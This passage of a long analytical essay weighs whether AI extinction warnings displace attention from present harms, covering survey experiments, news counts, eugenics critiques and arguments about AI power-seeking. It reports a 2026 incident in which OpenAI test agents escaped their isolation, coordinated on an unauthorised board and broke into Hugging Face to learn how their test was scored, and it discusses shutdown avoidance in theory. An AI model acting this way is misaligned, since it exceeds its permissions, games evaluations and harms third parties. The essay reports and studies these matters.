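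The reply goes slightly too far in claiming that the letter addresses none of these harms, since the reply itself endorses the letter's call for watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic. But it is right about the letter's main demand. A pause on training larger models would have left the existing ones on sale and done nothing for a worker traumatised by filtering their outputs.

A shorter warning followed on 30 May, a one-sentence statement signed by Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It doesn't mention discrimination or surveillance, so it doesn't rank extinction above them. Nature responded with an editorial telling people to stop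 talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, argues roughly that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether doing so draws attention from present harms.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, later stated the claim in its strongest form. His 2025 article *Artificial General Intelligence*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. If AGI is an illusion, officials waste any time they spend on it, even if their other work doesn't suffer. Readers who think AGI is possible will want separate evidence that officials neglected other work.

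In their paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter, but explain how a focus on extinction could displace attention to present harms. They write that work on near risks and work on distant ones could inform each other, but not while one side relies on arithmetic like Bostrom's, which will always put extinction first. This gives reason to expect displacement only where someone sets priorities this way, and Coefficient Giving's large commitments to health charities show that even a major funder of AI safety does not have to set them this way.

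### Shares and numbers

The two sides often measure different things. Suppose, in an invented example, that newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in the year before the warnings and 300 in the year after. Present harms are the subject of 60 per cent of the articles in the first year and 40 per cent in the second:

100 × 60% = 60 articles

300 × 40% = 120 articles

A critic can correctly say that present harms lost a third of their share of coverage, while a defender can correctly say that coverage of them doubled. The share matters more to a minister who has time for one AI bill and picks whatever subject dominates the news, and the number of stories matters more to a reporter who wants an editor to print another one about facial recognition.

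Neither figure measures the effect of the warnings, which depends on what coverage would have been without them. If ChatGPT alone would have led to 300 articles with the old mix of subjects, 180 would have been about present harms, so the warnings reduced that number by 60. If there would otherwise have been only 150 articles with that mix, 90 would have been about present harms, so the warnings added 30. A before-and-after count can't distinguish these cases, but an experiment can measure the effect of warnings, at least on its participants.

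### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on public concern

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their PNAS paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

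Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, the second's about its immediate dangers, and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

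Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For the "capability" question, they judged how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up two ideas, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

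The headlines about existential risk did change minds on their own subject. They raised the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The displacement claim predicts that they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate risks. Those results were as follows:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
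|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would have looked true by luck. Only the first result meets the usual standard of a P value below 0.05, and it goes against displacement, because people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

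The one negative result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A critic would expect this result if talk of human extinction makes a biased hiring program seem trivial. The effect was small, at less than 5 per cent of the range of the 1-to-10 scale, and it disappeared in the third study. That study should carry more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. But half the people in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so the effect could still differ between countries.

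In the third study, all the groups thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally. This suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't capture how people compare losing a job with human extinction.

### What the experiments leave open

The participants answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas Gebru and Torres are worried about years of warnings from famous scientists, which might have a different effect. And if the warnings of 2023 had already lowered concern about present harms, they would have lowered it in all four groups, including the control group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

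Participants who rate dangers on a scale also don't have to choose between them. They can give two dangers nine out of ten each, while a foundation that gives its whole budget to one has nothing left for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which comes closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusions on the ratings. Neither ratings nor rankings from the public show how editors choose front-page stories or how senators choose bills.

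A 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gives another reason for caution. It found that newspapers had more influence over which subjects people thought about than over their opinions on those subjects. Extinction warnings might likewise make people less likely to think about present harms in the first place. Hoes and Gilardi may have missed this effect because they asked about present harms directly, which made participants think about them.

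Hoes was careful in describing the result to the University of Zurich's news service, saying that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". On the other side of the dispute, the LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* says the paper showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but three surveys can't establish that. The post does make the good point that Hoes was unlikely to be biased toward a result that would please people with existential worries, since she had called those worries "sci-fi doom".

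There is further evidence that extinction worries the public less than nearer harms do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They attribute the weaker response to extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in grasping exponential growth and the messages' remoteness from their own lives. Because they want the public to press for AI regulation, they advise campaigners to talk about nearer harms. If they are right, someone who fears extinction has a practical reason to publicise present harms.

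### Counts of news coverage

Newspapers have given existential risk much less space than the critics' complaints suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal risks and threats to people's rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent, while privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 per cent.

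Environmental harm from AI's use of energy and water is the exception. It appeared in only 1.9 per cent of the articles, and existential risk appeared almost four times as often. Most critics list pollution among AI's present harms, and on this measure they can fairly say that journalists covered it less than a predicted harm. That doesn't show that coverage of existential risk caused the neglect of environmental harm.

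The count has some weaknesses. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from retrieving about three-quarters of the articles they wanted. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the articles they did retrieve, and it put about 15 per cent of a test sample in plainly wrong categories. The "societal risks" category also includes some speculation, such as about financial systems too complex for any human to understand. These weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the seven-to-one ratio. More seriously for the displacement claim, the published percentages combine the months before and after the warnings, so they can't show whether coverage changed.

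*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a smaller Swedish study, does cover the change. It searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces about AI from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74. Of these, 31 argued about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential ones, and 32 about neither. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and those on short-term risks rose the most. The paper opens by observing that much media attention since the pause letter had gone to extinction, but this was not the case in its own sample.

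The Swedish articles also suggest that warnings could add to coverage of present harms. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten ran a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another, whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The second piece reads like an answer to the first and may not have appeared without it. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second piece, later helped produce the count, but a colleague classified her article.

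Seventy-four articles from one country are limited evidence. Politicians and charities wrote none of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of them, so one person's writing could have changed the result. Coverage also differs between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared several and found differences in the amount of coverage for every type of risk except privacy and security.

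The critics' best evidence about the news concerns its vocabulary. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences about AI by the kind of situation they describe. After ChatGPT's release, the share of sentences expressing a warning roughly tripled, and the share describing a risky situation rose to 1.87 times its earlier level. References to unspecified "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more common. If these vague warnings took the place of specific complaints, such as those about data workers in Kenya, that would be a subtler displacement than the one critics usually describe. But ChatGPT's release came about four months before the pause letter, so the product itself may have caused much of the change.

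A University of Nottingham blog post found roughly 200 British newspaper articles on AI and existential risk between 2007 and 2023, which grew more urgent toward the end of that period. To test whether they displaced coverage of present harms, one would also have to count the articles on those harms over the same years.

### Research and legislation

A trade-off is most plausible in research, where time and grants are limited. The paper counts described earlier show more conference papers on ethics than on safety, though safety papers have been multiplying. Money for present harms has also grown. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. These grants are limited evidence, since they involve one funder and one institute, and foundations plan well ahead, so the Ford Foundation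 may have planned the second grant before the statement. Across philanthropy as a whole, both kinds of work appear to be gaining money, as in the invented example, with AI safety gaining it much faster. Critics who care about present harms' share of funding are right to complain, but to show that AI safety took money from their subjects, they would need evidence that Coefficient would otherwise have funded those subjects rather than work on malaria or pandemics.

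Critics have also compared documents to look for an effect on legislation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement's words in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues add that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the working groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

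These examples show that extinction entered official language quickly, but not that it displaced other concerns. Six months after von der Leyen's speech, the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which restricts uses of AI according to the risk they pose to people. The Commission had proposed the law before the warnings, so its passage is only modest evidence that they didn't draw attention from present harms. The clearest case of displacement in government is still Britain's decision to leave bias out of its AI institute's work. In California, by contrast, legislators passed several bills on present harms in the same session as the bill on catastrophe.

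### Whether loss of control is still speculative

The critics' argument depends on a contrast between existing harms and imagined ones. In 2023, DAIR could fairly easily class the letter's fears about "powerful digital minds" as imagined. Bareis and colleagues, whose review used a literature search from September 2024, still asked whether existential risks were "wishful worries", a historian's phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

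In July 2026 part of the contrast no longer held. OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could hack, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

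METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

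The agents did something their operators hadn't authorised, and the operators failed to stop them in time. The victim was a real company, where Mitchell was chief ethical scientist when she criticised the pause letter. Loss of control is therefore no longer purely speculative. The incident also fits safety researchers' long-standing prediction that a system pursuing a narrow goal may take harmful steps toward it that nobody asked for.

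Extinction is still a forecast. A break-in that people discovered and contained is very far from the death of everyone, and predicting the second from the first requires assumptions about how capable later systems will be, what they could do in the physical world and how badly human defences would fail. The incident refutes sceptics who thought that AI systems would only ever do as they were told, but it does very little to weaken the case of those who doubt that software could kill eight billion people.

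The incident also makes coverage harder to count. Bruinsma and colleagues define a short-term risk as a concrete problem here and now, so an article about the break-in would count as coverage of present harms. Allaham and colleagues put loss of control over AI, including cyber conflict, under existential risks. The same article could therefore support either side, depending on whose categories a researcher used.

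### The critics' reading: corporate negligence

A critic can accept every fact in these reports and draw a different lesson. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", DAIR wrote in 2023, and the principle applies easily to the events of July 2026. OpenAI chose to run hundreds of agents in a hacking test. Its barriers failed, and it took a week after the attack ended to discover whose agents were responsible. If a chemical company had let something escape from a test site and learned of it only after a neighbour complained, most people would ask who had approved the site rather than discuss the chemical's intentions. On this reading, talk of a rogue swarm helps OpenAI because it makes a management failure sound like something no one could have controlled.

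Critics who see warnings about AI as disguised advertising have a weaker case here. The incident may have made OpenAI's agents look powerful, but the company had to admit to an attack on another firm. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Negligence and loss of control can both explain the same incident, just as engineers may study the steel after a bridge collapses while a court studies the owner's conduct. But they imply different ways to prevent the next one. If ordinary care would have been enough, then liability, inspections and public reporting should work, as they do in other dangerous industries. If agents keep escaping tests run by companies that take every known precaution, there is also a technical problem that suing the builders won't solve.

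Either way, the two camps could support many of the same laws. Rules requiring AI companies to report such incidents and pay for the damage would hold builders responsible, as DAIR asks, and give safety researchers information they need. But they would not help a data worker in Kenya, whose complaint now competes for attention with another present harm as well as with a forecast of extinction.

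## Eugenic origins, funders' interests and the genetic fallacy

How believable extinction warnings are is a separate question from whether they take attention from present harms. Gebru and Torres offer two reasons for doubt that don't concern AI systems. They argue that the warnings come from a tradition with roots in eugenics, and that many of the people who give them depend on donors who already fear extinction. Documents can show how much of the link to eugenics is real, but whether the warnings' origins or funding should change anyone's estimate of the danger is a philosophical question.

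### Julian Huxley and the two waves

Eugenics, which Francis Galton founded, ranged in practice from "better baby" contests in early twentieth-century America to forced sterilisation. Torres writes in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* that California sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s, and that the Nazis studied its programme, hoping to copy it. The Nazis went on to forcibly sterilise more than 400,000 people, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*.

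Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave of eugenics from the second mainly by method, since the second would alter people directly instead of controlling who has children. When they think the second wave began is unclear. Torres has linked it to the genetic engineering of the 1970s, while Jaiswal reports that their paper places it in the 1990s. Their decision to divide the waves by method matters more than the dates, because transhumanists would say the important difference is coercion.

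Julian Huxley connects the two waves, and his part in both is well documented. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", published two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society, he wrote that the human species as a whole could "transcend itself" if it chose to. Bostrom discusses Huxley in his history of transhumanism (2005), so critics didn't invent the connection.

What Huxley passed on is much less clear. Most of his short essay is about poverty, ill health and wasted ability, though he also asks for quality of people over quantity. Torres grants that Huxley, watching the rise of Nazism in the 1930s, came to believe that eugenicists should reject racism. That makes him an unlikely source for the racism Torres finds in later transhumanists. Max More's extropians also organised three decades after the essay, on another continent and with a libertarian politics that Huxley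 didn't share. The shared word and hope are good evidence that the extropians' ideas came partly from Huxley. A historian would need letters, reading lists or teachers connecting the extropians to the earlier movement to show that they inherited its attitudes as well.

Gebru draws a more direct link between this history and AGI. In a conversation with Torres in Truthdig, she describes her surprise when she read the first book about AGI, published in 2007, and found that its co-editor Ben Goertzel wanted "transhuman AGI". According to Globaia, contributors to that book observed that general intelligence was an unpopular research subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray connected IQ with class and race. So the man who popularised the term AGI had transhumanist aims. His contributors knew about the dispute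 over IQ, but that doesn't show which side they took.

### Bostrom's email and his apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, wrote in an email to the extropians' mailing list that black people are more stupid than white people, and said he believed this. He was discussing how such blunt statements sound to outsiders. He added that he didn't dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly, then used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear him. Torres found the email in 2022, and another participant in the thread confirmed that it was authentic.

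Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, before Torres had written about the email. Torres writes in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg had apparently warned him. Bostrom repudiated the email, called the slur repulsive and mentioned donations to charities, including the Black Health Alliance. He also wrote that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes play any role in differences between groups. Many critics objected most to this passage, because it left open the claim he was apologising for. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom's website, told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

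Torres goes beyond these facts and finds it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996. Part of Torres's evidence is a 2002 paper in which Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures" among possible existential risks. Bostrom observes that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places, and imagines humanity evolving into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres stops quoting there, but Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, and that natural selection is too slow to matter before other developments make the question moot. Anyone who reads only the excerpt will mistake a risk that Bostrom largely dismisses for one that he urges people to fear. The passage also doesn't mention race, and Torres infers a racial meaning from white people's lower birth rates at the time.

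Torres has better evidence in a later chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, who repeat the claim about IQ and fertility, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers compares the test scores of black and white Americans and treats the larger families of "nonwhites" as part of the trend. Citing a paper doesn't mean endorsing all of it, but this citation makes it harder to treat the email as unrelated to Bostrom's later work.

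Other extropians wrote similar things. One member of the mailing list wished for the white and black races to be separated. In 1997 a group of extropians at MIT told first-year students in a pamphlet that the average woman and the average minority student there were less intelligent than their classmates. Torres acknowledges that some people on the list objected to the racist messages.

Torres claims that influential members of the community today express, promote "or at least" tolerate such views, but says that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds them. The evidence is strongest for tolerance. MacAskill, Ord, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all appeared on the writer Sam Harris's podcast after he had promoted Murray's work, and Torres knows of no leading longtermist who publicly objected to Harris's views on race. This is a fair criticism of their judgment, but it shows little about their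 beliefs on race and nothing about their knowledge of AI.

### Voluntary enhancement and state eugenics

Transhumanists have long replied that they condemn the old eugenics. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, rejects the old movement's coercion and its assumptions about race and class. On this view, California's officials did wrong because they operated on people without consent and held false beliefs about those people's worth. A couple who choose an embryo without a severe hereditary disease do neither. Some philosophers who defend such choices accept the name "liberal eugenics", so the two sides can agree that the practice is eugenics and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

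The aim of raising human intelligence has survived. In 2014 Bostrom co-wrote a paper estimating that ten rounds of embryo selection could add up to 130 IQ points. MacAskill has discussed cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities, or engineering people to be better researchers, as ways to keep technology advancing in a smaller population. Neither proposal requires the state to force anyone, but Julian Savulescu, a philosopher close to the movement who has written with Sandberg, once argued that people should have to undergo biological treatment to improve their morals.

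Torres's main answer is that liberal eugenics would not stay liberal. Torres predicts that societies would become more uniform, more unequal and less free. Suppose, for example, that a treatment raises children's test scores and costs $50,000. Rich parents buy it, and schools and employers come to expect the higher scores. Other parents must then borrow the money or watch their children fall behind, even though no official has ordered them to buy the treatment. Disabled people also worry that support for those with a condition will shrink once most parents screen it out.

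Defenders can reply that a government could pay for the treatment or ban it, and that expensive private schools have similar effects but aren't called eugenics. Torres's worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about markets and policy, and it would be just as strong if Huxley had never lived. It also has no bearing on loss of control, since a person can think that designing children is a terrible idea and still believe that an AI system might escape its makers' control.

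### When the origin of a belief matters

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described the "genetic fallacy" in their 1934 logic textbook. People commit it when they treat a belief's origin as settling whether the belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, after he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was poor evidence for the structure, but chemists accept the ring because of later measurements.

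Statistics is an example closer to eugenics. Galton introduced the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed many of the standard tests of whether a result could be due to chance, were committed eugenicists. Researchers now use those tests to check whether hiring software discriminates. Nobody should reject the results of those tests because of Pearson's politics, although his politics are a good reason to re-examine his own conclusions about immigrants.

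Sometimes, though, where a belief came from affects whether someone should hold it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that her belief comes entirely from the pill should stop relying on it until she checks a history book. Her belief is true, since Napoleon did lose, but the pill gave her no good reason to hold it.

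This is a debunking argument. Guy Kahane sets out its two premises in a 2011 paper on evolution and morality. The first is that a process explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that the process doesn't track the truth, which roughly means that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified, but the argument doesn't show that it is false.

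A critic who wants to debunk the fear of extinction this way has to support both premises. The research on grants doesn't establish that money explains why people hold the belief, since donors also choose people who already hold it. Transhumanist hopes explain the belief even less well, because someone who hopes for immortality and a superintelligent helper has a motive to think that AGI will go well. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about the singularity and only later concluded, contrary to his hopes, that it would probably kill everyone.

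Gebru and Torres could reply that the tradition contains both utopia and apocalypse, as religions often do. That may well explain why its members find the subject so important. But if the same tradition produces people certain of paradise and people certain of doom, it can't explain why a particular person believes in doom. Something else must, and the arguments about AI risk could be part of it.

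### What biased testimony is worth

Most people can't judge a technical argument about neural networks, so they rely on experts, and an expert's interests matter a great deal to them. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent belief that the risk is real. An independent expert then says that it is. This expert would say so with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.3 if it weren't:

Real, and the expert warns: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09

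Not real, and the expert warns: 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27

Belief after the warning: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27) = 25 per cent

Now suppose the reader learns that the expert's funding would make her warn with probability 0.9 in either case:

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.81) = 10 per cent

The warning has become worthless as evidence, so the reader returns to 10 per cent, and not to zero. Partial bias has a partial effect:

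| Expert | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it isn't | Reader's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Somewhat biased by funding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Warns equally often either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Bias removes some or all of the support that testimony gave a claim, but it doesn't refute the claim. The warning would lower belief below 10 per cent only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and there is no obvious way a grant from a worried donor would cause that.

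The critic has a good reply about the starting point. If the reader got her 10 per cent from newspaper articles that quoted the same funded experts, discounting the experts should lower that figure too. The reader would have to work out what she would have believed without them, and few people can do that with confidence.

The number of experts who agree can mislead in the same way. A second, equally reliable expert who reaches the conclusion independently would raise the reader's belief from 25 to 50 per cent, but one who only repeats the first should leave it at 25. A letter with hundreds of signatures may therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears, if most signatories learned the argument from the same few writers and didn't check it.

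### Whether Gebru and Torres commit the fallacy

The main argument of the First Monday paper doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres first argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. They then ask why so many researchers treat building one as an unquestioned goal, and answer with the history of eugenics. They use that history to explain why people pursue AGI, but their objection to building it rests on the argument about testing.

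An idea's origins also matter more when the idea is a goal than when it is a prediction. If a small group with a particular picture of the ideal human chose the goal of AGI, everyone else can reasonably ask whose interests the group considered. Gebru and Torres are asking for a say in that choice, and they don't need to show that anyone's forecast is wrong to do so.

The abstract claims that discriminatory attitudes remain in the AGI movement "as a result" of its eugenic roots. This is a causal claim, which could be true or false. The argument would commit the genetic fallacy only if it relied on the movement's origins alone as evidence of today's attitudes, but the paper also cites what living people have written.

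Opponents sometimes oversimplify the argument. *Robots are Racist*, a hostile Pirate Wires article about Gebru, reduces it to a syllogism in which all utopian thinking comes from eugenics, everyone working on AGI is utopian, and therefore they are all eugenicists. But Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to the TESCREAL ideologies.

Some passages outside the paper do go further. In the essay about Bostrom's email, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and remarks that effective altruists speak of reason and evidence as the eugenicists did. But if that vocabulary were a warning sign, it would count against nearly every profession that tries to measure anything, including medicine and Gebru's own.

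Gebru comes closest to the fallacy when she discusses Yoshua Bengio. She says in Truthdig that he talked to Max Tegmark and was "all of a sudden" a doomer, then wonders whether scientists adopt such beliefs because they want to feel important. She offers a cause and a motive for his view but doesn't answer his reasons for it. She is somewhat more careful with Hinton, because she adds that much of what he says on the subject makes no sense. There she at least judges his arguments, although she doesn't say which of them fail or why.

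In May 2023 she also wrote on Twitter that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle by writing about "rogue AI" and citing people like Bostrom, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported. If citing Bostrom is enough to make someone part of the bundle, hardly anyone can support the warning from outside it, because an expert who studies the question and ends up worried will almost certainly cite earlier work on it. Critics would then discount that expert's testimony because of its conclusion, and no amount of independent agreement could count as evidence.

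The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, a defender of effective altruism, errs in the other direction. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) sets aside how actual effective altruists behave as a sociological question of limited philosophical interest, and focuses on whether some version of their project is worth pursuing. That works well for a person deciding what to do with her salary, since she can examine the principles without considering who holds them. But a government deciding whose advice to take on AI has to know how these advisers behave and who pays them.

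### People who worried about AI outside these movements

A reader who sets aside testimony that funding or community might explain still has the arguments and the testimony of people who came to worry about AI risk some other way.

The idea that machines might take over is older than eugenics. In 1863, two years before Galton published his first articles on inherited talent, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day rule the world, though he may have been joking. Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a 1951 lecture, where he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1960, Norbert Wiener argued more practically that a machine may act too fast for people to interfere, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

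Longtermist donors can't have influenced any of these men. But Turing and Wiener were speculating about machines that nobody knew how to build, and they had no special knowledge of neural networks with billions of parameters. Their testimony is therefore independent but not very informative. It mainly shows that people can find the idea plausible without Bostrom's arithmetic.

Hinton and Bengio know far more about current systems, but their independence is open to question. Hinton used to think that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or further. He dropped that view in 2023, and has said that what recent language models could do changed his mind. In 2015, *The New Yorker* reported a conversation between him and Bostrom in which Hinton said he didn't expect such AI before 2070. Contact with a leading figure of the bundle hadn't changed his forecast for at least seven years,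 so it is a poor explanation for the change in 2023.

Gebru may be right that Tegmark influenced Bengio. But people can influence each other by giving reasons as well as by applying pressure, and a scientist who accepts a colleague's argument after testing it against what he knows is still using his own judgment. Other people close to Bengio evidently could hear the same arguments and reject them. Gebru reports that Bengio's brother, once her manager at Google, holds "the complete opposite view", and that Kyunghyun Cho, Bengio's former postdoctoral researcher, blames ideologies such as effective altruism for the talk of doom.

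Independent experts also disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years. Suppose all three are as reliable as the independent expert in the example, and that an expert who doesn't warn denies the risk. A denial then has probability 0.1 if the risk is real and 0.7 if it isn't. Two independent warnings raise the reader's belief from 10 to 50 per cent, and one independent denial brings it down again:

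(0.50 × 0.1) ÷ (0.50 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.7) = 12.5 per cent

That is almost where she started. The three men are also old colleagues, so treating their opinions as independent probably gives them too much weight. To learn much more, readers have to look at the arguments.

### Criticism on the merits

David Thorstad, the philosopher who questioned the arithmetic of longtermism, gives an example of how to criticize arguments about AI risk without appealing to their funders' interests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the claim that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. Thorstad takes his main version of the claim from a 2025 book chapter by Joe Carlsmith, who had set out a slightly longer version in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy.

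The claim depends on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad separates into three statements of increasing strength:

- Certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them.
- These agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but says that the catastrophic conclusion needs the last statement, which is much harder to support. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting disaster has to show that AI systems will lack such competing concerns or give them far too little weight.

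One argument that they will is that people can't specify goals precisely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put a version of this case to GPT-4o, a language model that was already well behind the best, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to misread an instruction so badly than the simple game-playing programs in most examples of the problem.

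Thorstad then turns to a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and treat shutdown as a state it can never leave. They prove that if one choice leads to more options than another, most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the choice with more options, or at least don't favour the other. Shutdown offers only one option, so for most shufflings the best policy is to avoid it.

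Thorstad objects that counting the ways rewards could be shuffled is weak evidence of which rewards a trained system will have. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to distribute those four values among the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Adding more crimes would raise that proportion, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training, however imperfect, doesn't assign a system's values at random either.

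He also shows that the counting argument proves too much. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world in the model, so by the same theorem most shufflings favour going there and staying. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, Dreamland gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, counting states was never a good guide.

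One reply to Thorstad is that a model that gives the right answer about tumours in conversation may still act differently when working toward a goal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although similar models could presumably have explained why hacking a stranger is wrong. But Thorstad could accept that agents sometimes take harmful steps toward their goals and still deny that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

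The other reply is that a person can worry about AI without believing that catastrophic power-seeking is likely across a wide range of agents. A 5 per cent chance that one widely used system behaves this way would be alarming enough. Thorstad's objections show that leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, but they don't show that the probability is tiny, and he doesn't claim that they do. He says that governments' great interest in the risk calls for an equally strong argument, and that weaker arguments for AI risk would make poverty, global health and the immediate harms of AI relatively more important.

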